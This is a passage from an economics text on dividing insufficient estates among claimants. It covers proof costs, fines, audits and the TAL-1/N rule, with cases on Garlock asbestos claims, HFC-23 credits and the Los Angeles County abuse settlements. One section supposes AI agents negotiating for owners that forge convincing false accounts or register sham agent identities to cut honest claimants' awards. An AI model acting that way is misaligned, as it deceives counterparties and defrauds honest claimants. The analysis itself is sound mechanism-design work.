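A less drastic approach is to discount only the part of a claim that nobody can check. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (Ertemel, 2026) studies claimants who all have the same certified amount and may also have a right to an extra amount that only they know about. The estate covers all the certified amounts with R left over, but R is not enough to cover all the possible extras.

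Suppose that m claimants, including one who is lying, ask for the extra. Ertemel shows that the liar gains at least R/m, or the whole extra amount if that is smaller, under every rule that is efficient, treats equals equally and never awards anyone more than they claim. The constrained equal awards rule keeps the gain at that minimum, so it reduces the incentive to lie as far as possible but doesn't remove it. Because the gain comes out of R rather than the whole estate, better records reduce what a liar can gain.

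The same idea can preserve differences between claimants. Suppose the three claimants can document only half of their entitlements, and these documented halves are 10, 20 and 60. If a court pays those amounts first and splits the remaining 30 equally, the claimants receive 20, 30 and 70. This is a large improvement on 40 each, and it doesn't require the court to believe anything it can't check.

But if the third claimant has lost all its papers, the documented amounts are 10, 20 and zero. The court then splits the remaining 90 equally, and the awards are 40, 50 and 30, so the claimant with the largest entitlement gets the least. A lender who knows the rule in advance can insist on a written contract, but someone injured by a stranger had no chance to get anything in writing.

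## Whether false claims can be made to cost more than they win

A court that can examine evidence can demand proof instead of ignoring the claims it doubts, and it can fine people who lie, so that a false claim costs more than it wins. But honest claimants have to produce the proof too, and if that costs too much, they will claim less than they are owed. Zumer and colleagues work out how high each cost can be, and which division rule gives a court the most freedom in setting them.

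### Two prices for a claim

In their model, every unit of a claim costs something to support. A claimant pays the *true rate*, written pT, for each unit up to its entitlement, and the *false rate*, pF, for each unit beyond it. The false rate is at least as high as the true rate. A claimant with an entitlement of t that claims c therefore ends up with:

award − pT × c, if c is at most t

award − pT × t − pF × (c − t), if c is more than t

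The rates are the same for everyone. No claim or entitlement exceeds the estate, but the entitlements together do.

Suppose a claimant pays 0.2 per unit for the true part of its claim and 0.6 per unit for the false part. If it is owed 20 and claims 20, it pays 4. If it claims 30, it pays 4 for the true part and 6 for the false part.

Whether the extra 10 units are worth 6 depends on the marginal gain, the amount that one more unit of claim adds to the award. A claimant who leaves out a true unit saves pT but loses the marginal gain, while one who adds a false unit wins the marginal gain but pays pF. So if the marginal gain lies between pT and pF, nobody has a reason to claim more or less than the truth.

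The marginal gain varies from case to case, and the court doesn't know the entitlements when it sets the rates. To make honesty the best policy in every case, it has to allow for the extremes:

pT ≤ the rule's smallest marginal gain

pF ≥ the rule's largest marginal gain

If the first condition fails, then in some case a claimant does better by leaving out its last true unit. If the second fails, then in some case a claimant gains by adding a first false unit. When both hold, a claimant can't gain from a large lie either, because each false unit loses it at least as much as it wins. The same reasoning covers under-claiming. If a claimant leaves out so much that the remaining claims no longer exceed the estate, each further unit it omits reduces its award by a full unit, which is worse still.

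The proof assumes that the award never jumps as the claim rises and that its slope has only a limited number of breaks, which is true of all the usual rules. Honesty is a claimant's best reply, even if the others lie, as long as its true claim and their stated claims together exceed the estate.

### Limits that apply to every rule

No rule's marginal gain can suit every pair of rates. Suppose three claimants divide an estate of 120 and each claims all of it. Their awards average 40, or a third of a unit per unit claimed, so at some point as the claims rose to 120, the marginal gain was a third or less.

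If all three claim 60, their awards still average 40, which is two thirds of a unit for each unit claimed. Any two of these claims already use up the estate, so the third cannot simply be paid in full. At some point, therefore, the marginal gain from claiming another unit was at least two thirds.

The same argument shows that with N claimants, the smallest marginal gain is at most 1/N and the largest is at least 1 − 1/N. So under any rule, the true rate is at most 1/N and the false rate is at least 1 − 1/N.

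| Claimants | Highest possible true rate | Lowest possible false rate | False rate as a multiple of the true rate, at these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |

The more claimants there are, the better the court has to be at making false claims expensive without burdening true ones. Rates of 0.2 and 0.6 can work for two claimants but not for three, because 0.6 is less than two thirds.

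### Why most rules need free proof

Under the proportional rule, the marginal gain can take almost any value between zero and one. If the others claim 119 out of 120, a claimant owed 2 wins about 0.98 by claiming one more unit. If the others claim only 1, a claimant owed 120 wins less than 0.01 from the last unit it claims. The rule therefore satisfies both conditions only if honest proof is free and the false rate is at least 1.

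Constrained equal awards has the same requirements, because its marginal gain is one up to the common limit and zero above it.

Constrained equal losses also needs free proof when there are three or more claimants. Suppose 120 is to be divided, two claimants ask for 120 each, and a third is owed 20. The first two lose 60 each and the third gets nothing. The third would get nothing even if it claimed 50, so any money it spends on proof is wasted. The rule does better against lies. If k claimants are receiving something and one of them claims an extra unit, the shortfall grows by one unit and each of the k bears 1/k of it. The one who claimed more therefore gains 1 − 1/k. Since k is at most N, a false rate of 1 − 1/N is high enough.

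For two claimants whose claims are capped at the estate, constrained equal losses gives the same division as the contested garment rule. Whenever the claims together exceed the estate, each extra unit claimed gains the claimant exactly half a unit, so honesty is the best policy if the true rate is at most one half and the false rate is at least one half.

The table shows what a claimant keeps after costs when the estate is 120, the true rate is 0.2 and the false rate is 0.6. The other claimant tells the truth throughout.

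| Owed | Owed to the other | Claims | Keeps under the proportional rule | Keeps under contested garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 20 | 14.5 | 11 |
| 20 | 110 | 30 | 15.7 | 10 |
| 120 | 10 | 120 | 86.8 | 91 |
| 120 | 10 | 110 | 88 | 88 |

Under the proportional rule, the claimant owed 20 gains by exaggerating because its first false unit wins about 0.78 and costs 0.6. It would do best by claiming about 38. The claimant owed 120 leaves out its last 10 units because they win less than 0.8 in total and cost 2 to prove. Under the contested garment rule, each false unit loses 0.1 and each true unit earns 0.3, so both claimants do best by claiming exactly what they are owed.

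Zumer and colleagues consider under-claiming to be as bad as making a false claim, but this example doesn't support that. When the larger claimant asks for 110 instead of 120, it keeps 1.2 more, and the smaller one receives its full 10 instead of 9.2. Both gain because they spend 2 less on proof. As long as the remaining claims cover the estate, leaving out a true unit only passes money to the others and saves the cost of proving that unit. The proportional rule's failure to keep proof worthwhile is therefore a much smaller flaw than its failure to deter lies.

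Under-claiming is more serious when it leaves a claimant with nothing. Suppose A is owed 60, B is owed 120, and the true rate is 0.55, slightly above the limit for the contested garment rule. A's claim would win 30 and cost 33, so A claims nothing and B gets the whole estate. Each unit A claims wins the same amount, so claiming only part of the 60 would also lose money. Under the proportional rule, A would still claim about 42. The contested garment rule allows the widest range of rates, but a rate just above that range can lead a claimant to drop its entire claim.

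### Why contested garment is the only such rule for two

With two claimants, the limits on the two rates meet at one half. A rule that works for every pair of rates allowed by those limits must therefore have a marginal gain of exactly one half whenever the claims exceed the estate, which determines the rule completely.

Suppose B claims y. If A claims 120 − y, the estate covers both claims and A receives 120 − y. Each further unit that A claims adds one half, so a claim of x gives A:

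(120 − y) + (x − (120 − y)) / 2 = (120 + x − y) / 2

This is the contested garment formula for claims no larger than the estate. With three or more claimants, no rule can have a constant marginal gain, because that gain would have to be both at most a third and at least two thirds.

### TAL-1/N

For larger groups, Zumer and colleagues return to the family of rules between constrained equal losses (θ = 0) and constrained equal awards (θ = 1). They set θ to 1/N and call the result *TAL-1/N*. Since no claim exceeds the estate, one N-th of the total claims can't exceed it either, so one formula covers every case. A claimant with a claim of c receives:

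max(c/N, c − β)

where β is the number that makes the awards add up to the estate. In other words, the rule works like constrained equal losses, but guarantees everyone at least one N-th of their claim.

A claimant who is receiving that minimum gains 1/N from each further unit claimed. A claimant on the other part of the formula shares the additional shortfall with at least one other claimant, so it gains between one half and 1 − 1/N. The smallest and largest marginal gains, 1/N and 1 − 1/N, are therefore exactly at the limits, and TAL-1/N makes honest claims the best strategy at every pair of rates for which any rule can do so.

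Other values of θ don't achieve this for three or more claimants. If θ is below 1/N, the guaranteed minimum is too small to pay for proof at a true rate of 1/N. If θ is above 1/N and everyone claims the whole estate, the rule gives them equal shares, and the last units each one claims add nothing to that share.

The second problem also affects the Talmud rule, which has a θ of one half. Aumann and Maschler proposed the rule in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (1985) to explain three divisions in the Babylonian Talmud. Zumer and colleagues' remark that an ancient principle turns out to be the best one is true only of the contested garment rule for two claimants. With three claimants, the Talmud rule also needs free proof. Nobody has established whether some rule outside this family does as well as TAL-1/N.

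To see how TAL-1/N deters exaggeration, suppose three claimants are each owed 60 and each get 40. If one of them claims 75, its award rises by 10, to 50. The penalty on the 15 false units is 9 at a false rate of 0.6, so the claimant still gains by lying, but at a rate of 0.7 the penalty is 10.5, which is more than the gain.

The rule disadvantages small claimants. If three parties are owed 20, 40 and 120, it gives them about 6.7, 16.7 and 96.7, compared with 13.3, 26.7 and 80 under the proportional rule. At a true rate of 0.2, the smallest claimant also has to spend 4 to collect its 6.7. According to *Claims Problems*, a lower θ always makes the division less equal. TAL-1/N therefore comes closer to constrained equal losses as the group grows, and in a large group the guaranteed minimum is very small.

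Even at suitable rates, some rules leave claimants indifferent between the truth and another claim. Under constrained equal awards, a claimant already at the common limit gets the same award if it claims somewhat less, so even when proof is free it has no reason to state the exact figure. TAL-1/N makes the truth strictly better than any other claim if the true rate is below 1/N and the false rate is above 1 − 1/N.

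### What honest claimants pay

When everybody tells the truth, nobody pays the false rate, but everybody still pays the true one. What remains for the claimants is:

E − pT × (the total of the entitlements)

Two claimants with entitlements of 20 and 110 and a true rate of 0.2 spend 26 of the estate's 120 on proof, even though neither lies. In the worst case, each is owed the full 120 and the true rate is 0.5. Each then receives 60 and spends all of it proving its claim, which uses up the entire estate.

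A court wants a low true rate and a high false rate. But the same documents and hearings affect both rates, so Zumer and colleagues assume that raising the false rate may raise the true rate and never lowers it. The court must make the false rate high enough to deter the most profitable lie the rule ever allows, and honest claimants then bear the cost in every case, even when lying would have gained little.

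Suppose proving a true unit always costs a third as much as supporting a false one. Under the contested garment rule, the court can set the cost of a false unit at 0.5, which makes the cost of a true unit about 0.17. Under the proportional rule, a false unit would have to cost 1, so a true unit would cost 0.33, but that rule works only if proof is free. TAL-1/N would work for up to four claimants, with a false unit costing 0.75 and a true unit 0.25. With five claimants, a false unit would have to cost at least four times as much as a true one, so no rule would work, however strict the court was.

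Zumer and colleagues prove that, among rules that give everyone a reason to tell the truth, none leaves the claimants with more than TAL-1/N. They don't examine whether the truth is worth what claimants lose to secure it, and in some cases the loss is greater than the benefit.

If claiming were free and nobody checked, both claimants would ask for 120 and get 60 each. With entitlements of 20 and 110, contested garment and a true rate of 0.2, they keep 11 and 83 after costs. The one owed more gains 23 and the other loses 49, which seems reasonable in return for dividing the estate roughly in line with what each is owed. But if the entitlements are 110 and 120, the awards are 55 and 65, and the claimants keep only 33 and 41 after costs. Both would rather split the estate equally without any proof. If one party is owed the whole 120, both prefer the equal split whenever the other is owed more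 than 72.

Deterring threats probably burdens innocent parties less than deterring false claims does. Someone who makes no threat has nothing to prove, but an honest creditor has to distinguish its claim from a false one that looks the same.

### Landsburg's model of costly lies

In an earlier model by the economist Steven Landsburg, claimants privately know their entitlements, and misreporting them also has a downside that grows with the size of the falsehood. Landsburg finds that when the claims add up to exactly the estate, only one rule makes honest reporting the best strategy, and that this rule generalises constrained equal losses.

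Equal losses would suit this case. Suppose two claimants are entitled to 20 and 100 and the estate is 120, enough to pay honest claims in full. If one of them claims an extra unit, there is a shortfall of one unit. Under equal losses, either claimant would bear half of that shortfall and gain half a unit from the lie. Under the proportional rule, the claimant owed 20 would keep about 0.83 of its first false unit, while the one owed 100 would keep only 0.17. A single penalty strong enough to deter the first would be far stronger than necessary for the second.

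The two-rate model adds the cost of telling the truth. TAL-1/N is no better than constrained equal losses at deterring exaggeration, since both need a false rate of 1 − 1/N. Its only advantage is that small claimants still have a reason to prove what they are owed, and that advantage disappears if proof is free.

Another way to reward small claims would be to remove the floor at zero from constrained equal losses. Each claimant would then always gain 1 − 1/N from claiming a further unit, and with three claimants even a true rate of 0.6 would not discourage honest claims. But if one party were owed 20 and two others 120 each, each would lose about 47, so the first would have to pay in about 27 and would rather stay away. The limit of 1/N on the true rate depends on letting people claim nothing and pay nothing.

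### Other kinds of cost

Zumer and colleagues assume that costs rise in proportion to the claim, as many lawyers' fees and fraud penalties do. Most importantly, this means that even the first false unit costs something. They mention a 2009 model by the economist Navin Kartik in which the cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, so small lies cost almost nothing. If exaggerating by z costs 0.01 × z² under the contested garment rule, a claimant does best by adding 25 to its claim, which costs 6.25 and wins 12.5. Because the first false unit costs so little, only a rule that gives nothing for it can make people perfectly honest. A court that punishes gross fraud severely but ignores small exaggerations should therefore expect them to be common.

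A fixed filing fee doesn't discourage exaggeration, because it doesn't affect how much a claimant asks for once it has decided to file. But it can discourage small honest claims. In the earlier example, the claimant owed 20 kept 11 under the contested garment rule, so a fee of 12 would deter it from filing.

Paying lawyers a percentage of the award, instead of a fee for the claim, removes the reason to under-claim, because no unit can then cost more than it wins. It also reduces the gain from lying. If the lawyer takes a third, a false unit under the contested garment rule leaves the claimant with a third of a unit, and a fine of that amount is enough to deter it. But the lawyers collect 40 of the 120, more than the 26 that the claimants spent on proof in the example.

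### Debts larger than the estate, and estates that cover everything

The cap on claims suits a dispute about who owns a particular object, since nobody can own more than all of it. It suits loans less well, because a bankrupt firm may owe one creditor more than it has left. Zumer and colleagues acknowledge that the contested garment rule has a constant marginal gain only because of the cap. If one creditor is owed 240 and another 120, a court dividing 120 between them could count both claims as 120, and nobody would waste money proving the rest. But it would pay the two creditors the same, although one is owed twice as much.

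The assumption that entitlements exceed the estate is harder to defend, because the court may not know whether they do. In the earlier example, where the estate more than covers entitlements of 60 and 40, A would make a profit of 8 by claiming 20 false units at a false rate of 0.6, whichever rule applied. Raising the false rate to 1 would remove that profit, since the marginal gain never exceeds 1 under the usual rules. A cautious court would therefore choose a false rate of at least 1 under any rule. The proportional rule would then deter lies as well as TAL-1/N does, and the choice between them would depend on how much it mattered that people might not claim their full entitlement.

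### Telling true claims from false ones

The model also assumes that false units cost more than true ones, which requires someone to recognise false units at least some of the time. Suppose any unit costs 0.2 to support, and the court catches a quarter of false claims and fines them 2.4 per false unit. The expected cost of a false unit is then 0.2 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.8, or more if a liar also loses its award. With five claimants, costs of 0.2 per true unit and 0.8 per false unit are just sufficient.

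But courts make mistakes. If this one also wrongly fined one true unit in twenty, the true rate would rise by 0.12 to 0.32, and no rule could then make honesty the best policy in every case for five claimants. A higher fine would penalize lying more, but it would also make honest claims riskier, which is one reason to expect the two rates to rise together.

The distinction is even less clear when the claimants themselves don't know what they are owed. A firm that estimates its lost profits at 50 might be owed 30 or 70. If the court fines the firm for claiming any more than the court later decides it is owed, the firm has a reason to claim less than its honest estimate.

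### AI agents with no court above them

Two AI agents negotiating for their owners could easily adopt the cap on claims, since both can see how large the estate is, even if they don't know whether the entitlements exceed it. Costs in proportion to the claim would probably have to be imposed, because an agent that can write a convincing set of false accounts can change a 60 to a 120 with no extra effort. Forging a record may even be easier than finding a real one, and if false units take less effort to claim than true ones, no rule can make honesty the best strategy.

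TAL-1/N is also weak when agents can create new identities, because the rule depends on the number of claimants. In the example with entitlements of 20, 40 and 120, if the largest claimant registers three more agents that claim nothing, N rises from three to six. The smallest claimant's award then falls from 6.7 to 3.3, less than the 4 it costs to prove its claim at a true rate of 0.2. If the smallest claimant withdraws, the largest claimant's award rises from 96.7 to 100. Nobody has made a false claim, so nobody pays the false rate. Counting only agents with positive claims wouldn't help much, since each new agent could claim a tiny amount. Under the proportional rule, extra names don't change what anyone receives on a true claim.

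The biggest difficulty is the lack of an authority that can tell true claims from false ones. Without one, both must be charged at the same rate. No rule can then make honesty the best policy for three or more claimants. For two claimants, the contested garment rule can, but only at a rate of exactly one half. The charge on each unit claimed then equals what that unit wins, so each claimant is indifferent between the truth and any other claim that makes the total exceed the estate.

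The agents could try to make true claims easier to support than false ones. If both sides sign a record of each transaction at the time, true claims become almost free to prove and false ones become difficult to support. The choice of rule then matters much less. Without such records, each agent could deposit, say, 0.6 per unit claimed with a third party and get back the deposit for each unit it proves. An honest agent would lose little more than the cost of proof. But the third party has to decide what counts as proof, as a court would, and both agents have to trust it with their money.

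Without a third party, the only deterrent to false claims by A may be B's threat to refuse a deal, as in Wolitzky's model, and B can use that threat against true claims too. If B can penalize A for claims that B calls false, B gains by calling A's honest claims false, and A again loses more by telling the truth.

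## Whether claims can be audited, and what audits have found

Making every claimant prove every unit they claim is expensive, and honest claimants bear much of the cost. An auditor could deter lies for much less by checking a few claims at random and fining liars heavily. But this works only if liars can pay the fine and a check would reveal their lies.

### The arithmetic of random checks

Suppose one extra unit of claim wins g. With probability q an auditor checks it, and a liar who fails the check gives up the gain and pays a fine of f. On average, a false unit then brings in:

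(1 − q) × g − q × f

Lying doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means:

f ≥ g × (1 − q) / q

Under the contested garment rule, g is one half. If the auditor checks one claim in ten, the fine must be at least 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 4.5 for each false unit. In the running example, with an estate of 120 and entitlements of 60 and 120, A can raise its award from 30 to 60 by claiming 120. The table shows what would deter this.

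| Chance of a check | Smallest fine per false unit | Fine for claiming 120 instead of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 30 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 90 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 270 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 2,970 |

Under the proportional rule the fine may have to be almost twice as large, because g can come close to 1.

Strictly, q is the chance that the auditor finds the lie, which may be much lower than the chance that the auditor examines the claim. An auditor who examines every claim but recognizes only one lie in ten needs the same fine as one who examines a tenth of the claims and catches every lie among them.

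The chance of detection also depends on how many people lie. If an auditor can investigate ten claims and 20 are suspicious, each liar has a 50% chance of being checked. With 100 suspicious claims the chance drops to 10%, and the fine has to be nine times as large to deter lying. Each additional liar makes the others safer, so widespread lying can sustain itself.

The auditor's mistakes also harm honest people more when checks are rare and fines are large. Suppose the auditor checks A's true claim of 60 one time in 10, and in one check out of 20 wrongly decides that half of it is false. A then gets 15 instead of 30 and pays a fine of 135. This happens in only one case in 200, but it leaves A with a net loss of 120.

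### Liars who cannot pay

A fine of 270 means little to a claimant who doesn't have 270. If a lie gains G in total, and the most the liar can lose apart from that gain is L, the auditor has to find the lie with a probability of at least:

G / (G + L)

A gains 30 by lying. If A can pay a fine of 60, the auditor has to find the lie a third of the time to remove the expected gain. If the court can only withhold the 30 that A would have received honestly, the auditor has to find it half the time. A stranger with an invented claim and no assets has nothing to lose, so only certain detection removes the gain. Fines therefore work worst against people whose claims are entirely false.

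An agent that can abandon its name after a failed check is in the same position as the penniless stranger, and it can also keep trying. If it files ten invented claims under ten names and the auditor checks one in ten, about nine will get through.

A court could ask for a deposit in advance, but it doesn't know which units are false, so it has to take the deposit on all of them. At a 10% chance of a check, an honest A would need to deposit 270 to claim 60 and receive 30. A reputation worth 270 in future business can serve the same purpose, since the agent has that much to lose, but even honest newcomers don't have one.

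### Choosing which claims to check

Choosing at random which claims to audit is simple but wasteful. Zumer and colleagues point to several economic models of costly checking that do better, although none was written for bankruptcy.

In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a lender can't see what a borrower's project earned without paying to check. If the lender follows a fixed rule about when to check, the best contract is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a set sum and the lender checks only when the borrower says it can't pay. The borrower must owe the same amount for every report the lender accepts without checking, since otherwise it would always make the one with the smallest payment.

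For claims, this means a court must give the same award for every claim it accepts without checking. It could, for example, pay 30 to anyone who asks and demand proof only from those who want more. In the running example, A would take the 30, and B would prove its claim and get 90. The court would reach the contested garment division with one check instead of two. But strangers could also ask for the 30, so the court would still have to know who is a genuine party.

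In Kim Border and Joel Sobel's 1987 model, an authority collects money from people whose wealth it can't see, and it sets the payments and the chance of an audit together. Nobody can pay more than they own, so huge fines are impossible. The authority audits people who report little wealth more often than people who report a lot, and it gives some money back to those whom an audit shows to be honest. Claimants are tempted to overstate rather than understate, so a court would reverse the order and check large claims more often.

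The reward for honesty replaces part of the fine. Suppose again that A can lose no more than its award. Without a reward, the auditor then has to find a lie half the time to deter it. If the court pays A an extra 60 whenever a check confirms its claim, a quarter of the time is enough. An honest A then gets 30 + 0.25 × 60 = 45 on average, and a lying A gets 0.75 × 60 = 45. The reward costs the court 15 on average, so it is worth paying only if checks are expensive.

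Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman's 2014 model involves no money. An organizer has one indivisible item to give away, and each candidate privately knows how much good they would do with it. The organizer can check a candidate at a cost. The best method is a *favored-agent rule*, which names one candidate in advance as the default winner.

Suppose two research teams want the same machine, and the organizer favors one of them. Each team would produce a benefit between 0 and 120, with every value equally likely, and checking a claim costs 15. If the other team claims 60 or less, the favored team gets the machine without a check. If the other team claims more than 60, the organizer checks the higher of the two claims, and the team that made it gets the machine if the claim is true.

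The threshold is 60 because checking and not checking produce the same average when the other team's benefit is 60. Giving the machine to the favored team without checking produces 60 on average. Checking first and giving it to whichever team benefits more produces 75 on average, or 60 after deducting 15 for the check. When the other team's benefit is above 60, checking produces more on average, even after the deduction.

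Neither team gains by lying, because the other team can never win without a check and the favored team's claim doesn't affect whether it wins by default. The only penalty is losing the machine, so the rule is attractive when liars can't pay fines. But it can be hard on the other team, which loses with a true benefit of 55 to a favored team that would produce 5.

### Evidence that people can hide but not forge

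In 1999, Nir Dagan, Roberto Serrano and Oscar Volij showed that an authority can apply any tax rule if taxpayers know and report each other's incomes. Their result relies on a one-sided check, because people can hide income but can't show money they don't have.

A creditor can hide a signed contract but may be unable to forge one. If all evidence could be hidden but not forged, a court could consider only documented claims. Nobody could overstate a claim, and under claim monotonicity nobody would gain by hiding a contract, so the court would learn the true claims without fines.

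But some documents reduce a claim, and a claimant can leave them out. If A lent 120 and has already recovered 60, the loan contract supports a claim of 120, but the receipt reduces it to 60. A will show the court the contract and not the receipt, so all of A's evidence is genuine but the claim is twice what it should be. The debtor can usually produce the receipt if it made the payment itself, but not if the 60 came from somebody else, such as an insurer or a guarantor.

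### The Garlock asbestos case

The outcome of a large American bankruptcy depended on evidence of this kind. Garlock made asbestos gaskets for pipes and valves. People with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer nearly always caused by asbestos, sued it along with dozens of other companies. Garlock filed for bankruptcy in 2010 with more than 4,000 of these claims pending. A judge then had to estimate what it owed these claimants and people who would fall ill later.

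*Order Estimating Aggregate Liability* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2014) describes two estimates of Garlock's liability that were about a billion dollars apart. The claimants' representatives extrapolated from Garlock's past settlements to get $1 billion to $1.3 billion, while Garlock analysed the merits of the claims and got about $125 million.

The higher estimate assumed that past settlements reflected what Garlock really owed. Judge George Hodges allowed Garlock full access to the evidence in 15 closed cases and found that claimants or their lawyers had withheld evidence in all 15.

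Most of the withheld evidence was about exposure to other companies' products. Most makers of asbestos insulation, which gave off far more dust than gaskets did, had gone bankrupt before Garlock and left trusts to pay their victims. The fewer of these products a claimant mentioned, the more of the blame seemed to fall on Garlock. In the 15 cases, claimants suing Garlock disclosed exposure to the products of about two bankrupt companies on average and left out about 19 others.

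In a Philadelphia case that Garlock settled for $250,000, the claimant's lawyers stated that he had no personal knowledge of exposure to bankrupt companies' products. Six weeks earlier, in another company's bankruptcy, they had filed his sworn statement that he had regularly breathed dust from that company's pipe covering. In a Texas case that ended in a $1.35 million verdict, the claimant denied knowing the name of a company his lawyers had filed a claim against the day before.

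These people were really ill, and many of them were probably owed money by somebody. The inflated part was Garlock's share.

We can't infer from the 15 cases how common the practice was. Garlock had resolved about 20,000 mesothelioma cases, and nobody presented these 15 as a random sample. If they had been, finding a problem in all 15 would have been strong evidence that more than 80% of all cases were affected. But Garlock had paid large sums in these cases, so they may well have been among the worst. The judge also relied on broader evidence. Garlock identified 205 more cases with conflicting statements, and almost half of the 161 cases in which it had paid at least $250,000 involved misrepresented exposure.

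The judge used the 15 cases to reject the settlement history as a guide, but the estimate of $125 million was based on other evidence. Garlock's expert used questionnaires answered by the claimants' law firms to calculate that a typical claimant alleged exposure to the products of 36 companies and would collect $1 million to $1.5 million in total. For states where each company pays only its own share, he divided the total by 36. He then multiplied the result by the claimant's chance of winning, which he put at 8% based on Garlock's trials in the 1990s. By his calculation, a claim in such a state was worth roughly $2,200 to $3,300, compared with an average settlement of $75,000.

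Hidden evidence doesn't explain the whole difference. Winning a case at trial cost Garlock far more than $75,000, so it had reason to settle even claims it expected to defeat. The judge excluded the legal costs Garlock avoided by settling from his estimate because they weren't part of what it owed. The settlements therefore reflected both an inflated claim and something much closer to a threat, since a claimant could impose the cost of a trial whether or not the claim was valid. Garlock itself had offered a fund of $270 million, more than twice the judge's figure.

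The claimants had a reasonable reply to part of the accusation. Some trusts accept placeholder claims, or presume that anyone who worked at a certain site was exposed, so filing with a trust requires less proof than a lawsuit does. Mesothelioma typically appears more than 30 years after exposure, and a dying person may not remember which brands of insulation were in a shipyard. The judge accepted that the standards differed, but not that this explained why people could identify products for the trusts that they couldn't identify when suing Garlock. He found that the practice had unfairly inflated what Garlock paid, but did not rule on whether it was improper.

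The audit succeeded because the claimants had made two sets of statements with opposite incentives. They benefited from naming few products against Garlock and many against the trusts. An auditor could see that the two sets didn't match without finding out what had happened in a shipyard decades earlier. Most claimants make only one set of statements, so an auditor will rarely have this advantage.

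### Factories that made more waste

The Garlock claimants left out facts. Some chemical plants appear instead to have changed the actual conditions they were reporting, so an auditor comparing their claims with their meters would have found nothing wrong.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, companies could earn tradable credits for cutting emissions, including by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The gas warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earned thousands of credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, plants in developing countries could destroy it for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. At such prices, plants could profit from producing extra HFC-23 just to destroy it.

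Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined projects in Russia that destroyed HFC-23 and another strong greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride. They found that the plants generated far more of these gases between 2008, when they began to earn credits, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that the projects dropped safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports no corresponding rise in the plants' main products, which should also have increased if the plants had simply been busier.

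The timing makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, but it doesn't prove intent. Kollmuss told The Daily Star (*Carbon credits like 'printing money'*) that researchers could point to the facts but couldn't prove fraud, and a Russian carbon-market expert disputed the accusation.

A separate credit scheme for developing countries provides similar evidence. Schneider's earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't earn credits for it. Another study of that scheme found that some plants had increased production in the years that would set their baseline, and so earned too many credits, but that others had earned too few. These errors may have cancelled out overall, which would limit the harm to the climate, but some plants still gained while others lost.

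The plants in these cases did produce and destroy the gas. The doubt was about how much they would have produced without the credits, which cannot be measured directly. An auditor can estimate it from past production, but as the baseline years showed, a plant that expects this has a reason to inflate its production beforehand. A better test is whether the waste gas has increased faster than the main product, but this works only if the auditor knows the normal ratio between them.

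This kind of claim is close to a threat. A plant that makes extra waste to be paid for destroying it is selling protection from a harm it created for the purpose, much like Diffractor's party that acquires a harmful option and is paid not to use it. If the payments stop and the gas escapes, the gas does physical damage. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimated that about three quarters of the credits from the scheme that included the Russian plants probably didn't represent additional cuts. They calculated that using those credits may have raised emissions by about 600 million tonnes. That figure covers every type of project in the scheme, and many of the doubtful credits did not involve plants making extra waste.

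### The Los Angeles County settlement

An auditor can check much less when the only evidence of harm is the claimant's memory. In 2025, Los Angeles County agreed to pay $4 billion to settle more than 11,000 claims of childhood sexual abuse in its juvenile halls, foster homes and shelters. Some of the claims were about events decades ago. When the county approved a second settlement later that year, for $828 million, a county representative told the Daily Journal that most cases were so old that the county no longer had internal documents to assess them.

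The first public allegations of fraud came in October 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) spoke to seven people who said they had received money to sue the county. Two said someone had told them to make up stories of abuse. But most of the seven said they had been abused, and hadn't planned to sue until a stranger offered them cash on the pavement. Paying people to sue breaks California law, but it doesn't make their claims false. The claims all came from one firm, Downtown LA Law Group, which denies paying clients.

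The county requires every claimant to submit a detailed statement under penalty of perjury, and retired judges decide how much each one gets. Los Angeles County (2025) announced a further review of that firm's claims, which may include interviews and demands for more proof. Anyone whose claim a judge finds fraudulent gets nothing. *L.A. County to pay out an additional $828 million* reports that the county refused to describe its screening methods in more detail because fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. The secrecy makes sense, but it also makes it harder for honest claimants to know what evidence would help.

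District Attorney Nathan Hochman opened a criminal investigation in November 2025. Granda (2025), in *Los Angeles County DA launches probe into fraudulent claims*, noted that there were thousands of legitimate victims. In January 2026, Hochman asked the county to wait at least six months before paying anyone. The county agreed to put about $396 million into a trust and temporarily withhold payments, according to Insurance Journal's *LA County Told to Pause $4B in Abuse Payouts* (2026).

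In June, Los Angeles County District Attorney Hochman asked a court to stop payments until the end of the year. His office's *District Attorney Hochman Files Application to Intervene* (2026) put forward the most widely repeated number in the dispute, that as many as 81% of the claims may be fraudulent.

The 81% figure is an allegation. Sharman's *L.A. County Begins Making Nearly $5 Billion in Payouts to Survivors* reports that investigators found "markers" of fraud, which they described only vaguely, in that share of reviewed claims. The share of false claims this implies depends on how often the markers also appear in true ones. If they appear in every false claim and half of the true ones, 62% of the reviewed claims are false, but if they appear in every false claim and three quarters of the true ones, only 24% are.

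Honest claimants have a large financial interest in removing false claims. The settlement averages about $364,000 per claim, before lawyers' fees. If 81% of the claims were false and the judges rejected them all, the rest would average about $1.9 million. Hochman made this argument and said he was acting for the real victims.

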